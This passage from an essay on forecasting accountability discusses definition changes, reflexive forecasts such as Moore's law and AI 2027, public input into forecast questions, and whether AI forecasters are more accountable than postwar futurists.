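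The new definition is reasonable, and the forecasters announced the change. But someone who reads only the edited materials may not learn that the old ones implied something else. The condition also makes the forecasts harder to score. Suppose AGI has not arrived by 2036 and several governments have passed laws on AI. The forecasters could say the laws had slowed progress, while critics could say the forecast was wrong. To prevent this, the project could state now how much intervention would void its forecasts, or publish a second set of dates for what it actually expects to happen.

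Changing the measure after a miss causes a similar problem. The project's largest error was about how many Americans would name AI as an important issue. Its forecasters counted this as a miss, but wondered if they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than the survey suggested. They may be right about the survey, but a forecaster who reconsiders only the measures that gave bad results will end up with a flattering record.

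Most forecasters lose little when they are wrong. A tournament forecaster loses rank and a trader loses money, but an author or an executive usually loses nothing, and a bold forecast that comes true can make someone famous. Hines noticed that anyone who makes enough predictions will get one right, and can then complain that nobody listened, without mentioning the dozens that failed. The best remedy is a complete list of a person's forecasts kept by somebody else.

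### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast is harder to check against events when it has influenced them, an effect called reflexivity. If the council's panel expects robots by 2031 and the council sets up a rental scheme as a result, robots may arrive earlier than they would have, and the panel will look better at forecasting than it was. If the panel predicts that many residents will fall at home and the council fits handrails in response, the panel will look worse than it was.

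Moore's law is the best-known example in technology. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the observation became a target. The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its planning documents in the 1990s, and every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

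Sarma and colleagues think a shared target of this kind can be useful, because chip makers, investors and governments could plan for the same dates. But believing a forecast is not enough to make it come true. The 1964 panel's forecast of fusion power by 1986 failed even though governments spent heavily on fusion. Moore's forecast held partly because engineers could keep making components smaller.

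Critics of short AI timelines worry about a more dangerous version of the same effect. They fear that a credible forecast of AGI within a few years will make companies and governments think a rival may get there first, so they will spend more and test less. AGI would then arrive sooner and with less preparation, and a forecast published as a warning would have helped to cause what its publishers feared. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that presenting AGI as imminent helps to justify fast investment and light regulation, and that changing timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. *AI 2027*, whose website almost a million people visited within weeks, is an obvious case to consider, since much of its plot is a race between America and China.

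Defenders of publishing forecasts can reply that the companies do not need outsiders to tell them AGI may be near, because their leaders were already saying so and the companies have better data. If independent forecasters kept quiet, the companies would race just as hard, but the public and most officials would know less. Sarma and colleagues add that shared timelines can help people coordinate safety research and regulation. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a company slows down in time.

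Nobody has measured how much forecasts speed up AI development, and it would be hard to do because we can't observe what would have happened without them. The replies are a convincing answer to the view that independent forecasters should not publish short timelines. They are less convincing when the readers are governments, which may know much less than the companies do and so have more reason to react to a forecast. In RAND's exercises, players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass normal procedures. A forecaster who expects officials to read a short timeline should therefore explain that it doesn't settle other questions, including whether being first would bring such an advantage.

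Reflexivity can also make a useful forecast inaccurate. If a forecast of AGI by 2030 persuades governments to slow development and AGI arrives in 2040, the forecaster will get a bad Brier score even though the warning worked. Forecasters can reduce this problem with conditional forecasts, giving one probability of AGI by 2030 if governments act and another if they do nothing.

### Who gets to define the future

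In 1967 the journalist Andrew Kopkind warned in his article "The Future Planners", which Sackman quotes, that government and corporate elites would monopolise "the business of question-asking". They could then shape the attitudes of a society they claimed to serve as neutral technicians. Their control over the choice of questions is a problem even if every answer is accurate. If forecasters only ask when robots will do the housework, people may come to assume that robots should do it.

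Informed speculation about the future was older than the futures institutes. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*, much of the public discussion of America's future still relied on such speculation by elites and intellectuals in the late 1950s, when *The New York Times* and *Life* tried to start a debate about the country's national purpose.

Flechtheim, a professor in Berlin by the late 1960s, considered both Cold War systems totalitarian and wanted to take control of the future away from them. Andersson quotes two definitions of futurology that show the divide Flechtheim faced. A West German encyclopaedia of 1968 defined it as the systematic and critical analysis of future issues, while an East German dictionary of 1967 defined it as an attempt by bourgeois scientists in imperialist states to predict the development of capitalism.

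Sackman's complaints about Delphi were mostly technical, but he ended similarly, suggesting that the right to help shape one's own and society's future might be the greatest human right. He wanted polls to sample attitudes to the future from every part of the population, and he thought researchers who used anonymous experts should have to prove that their panel was not a narrow elite.

AI forecasting has done a little of this. LEAP puts its questions to the public as well as to experts, and several platforms let anyone propose a question. But LEAP mainly asks people what they expect, and they may expect things they would vote against. Most of the people who choose the most influential questions still work at a few organisations with overlapping funders.

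The public can reasonably claim a say in which outcomes forecasters study and in what officials do about them. This doesn't extend to voting on the probabilities, because public opinion doesn't determine whether a robot will fold laundry by 2031, and a forecast that changed to suit it would be useless. The council could ask residents over 75 what they want to know before it writes its questions. They might care less about when robots will do the washing-up than about whether people will still visit them once robots do, and the panel could forecast that too.

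### Has AI forecasting escaped the old problem?

The claim that AI forecasting has overcome the lack of accountability in postwar futures studies depends on six premises. Together, they support only the narrower claim that some AI forecasters are much more accountable for their methods and short-range forecasts than Delphi panels were.

1. Forecasters in the old field rarely had to answer for their forecasts. This is largely true. Gordon, Albright and Hines checked some of them, but only years later, and the checks seem to have cost nobody anything.
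2. AI forecasters put names, dates and probabilities to their claims. The best-known independent ones do, and so do tournament forecasters, if a lasting pseudonym counts as a name. Survey respondents stay anonymous, and company leaders often leave out the probability.
3. Somebody compares these claims with what happens. This is true of many forecasts that look a year or two ahead. The forecasters often do the comparing themselves, however, and their choices matter: the pace of *AI 2027* came out at 65% or 84% depending on how its authors averaged the same predictions.
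4. Forecasters who do badly lose something by it. Traders and tournament forecasters do. For most others the premise is false, or at least nobody has shown that it is true.
5. People who answer for short-range forecasts thereby answer for long-range ones. This is true of method, because outsiders can criticise a model of 2040 as easily as a model of next year. It is not yet true of accuracy, since no forecast of AGI has a score.
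6. It is enough to answer for accuracy and method. An investor who risks only her own money may agree. A council resident, or anyone else who has to live with a decision based on the forecast, has good reason not to.
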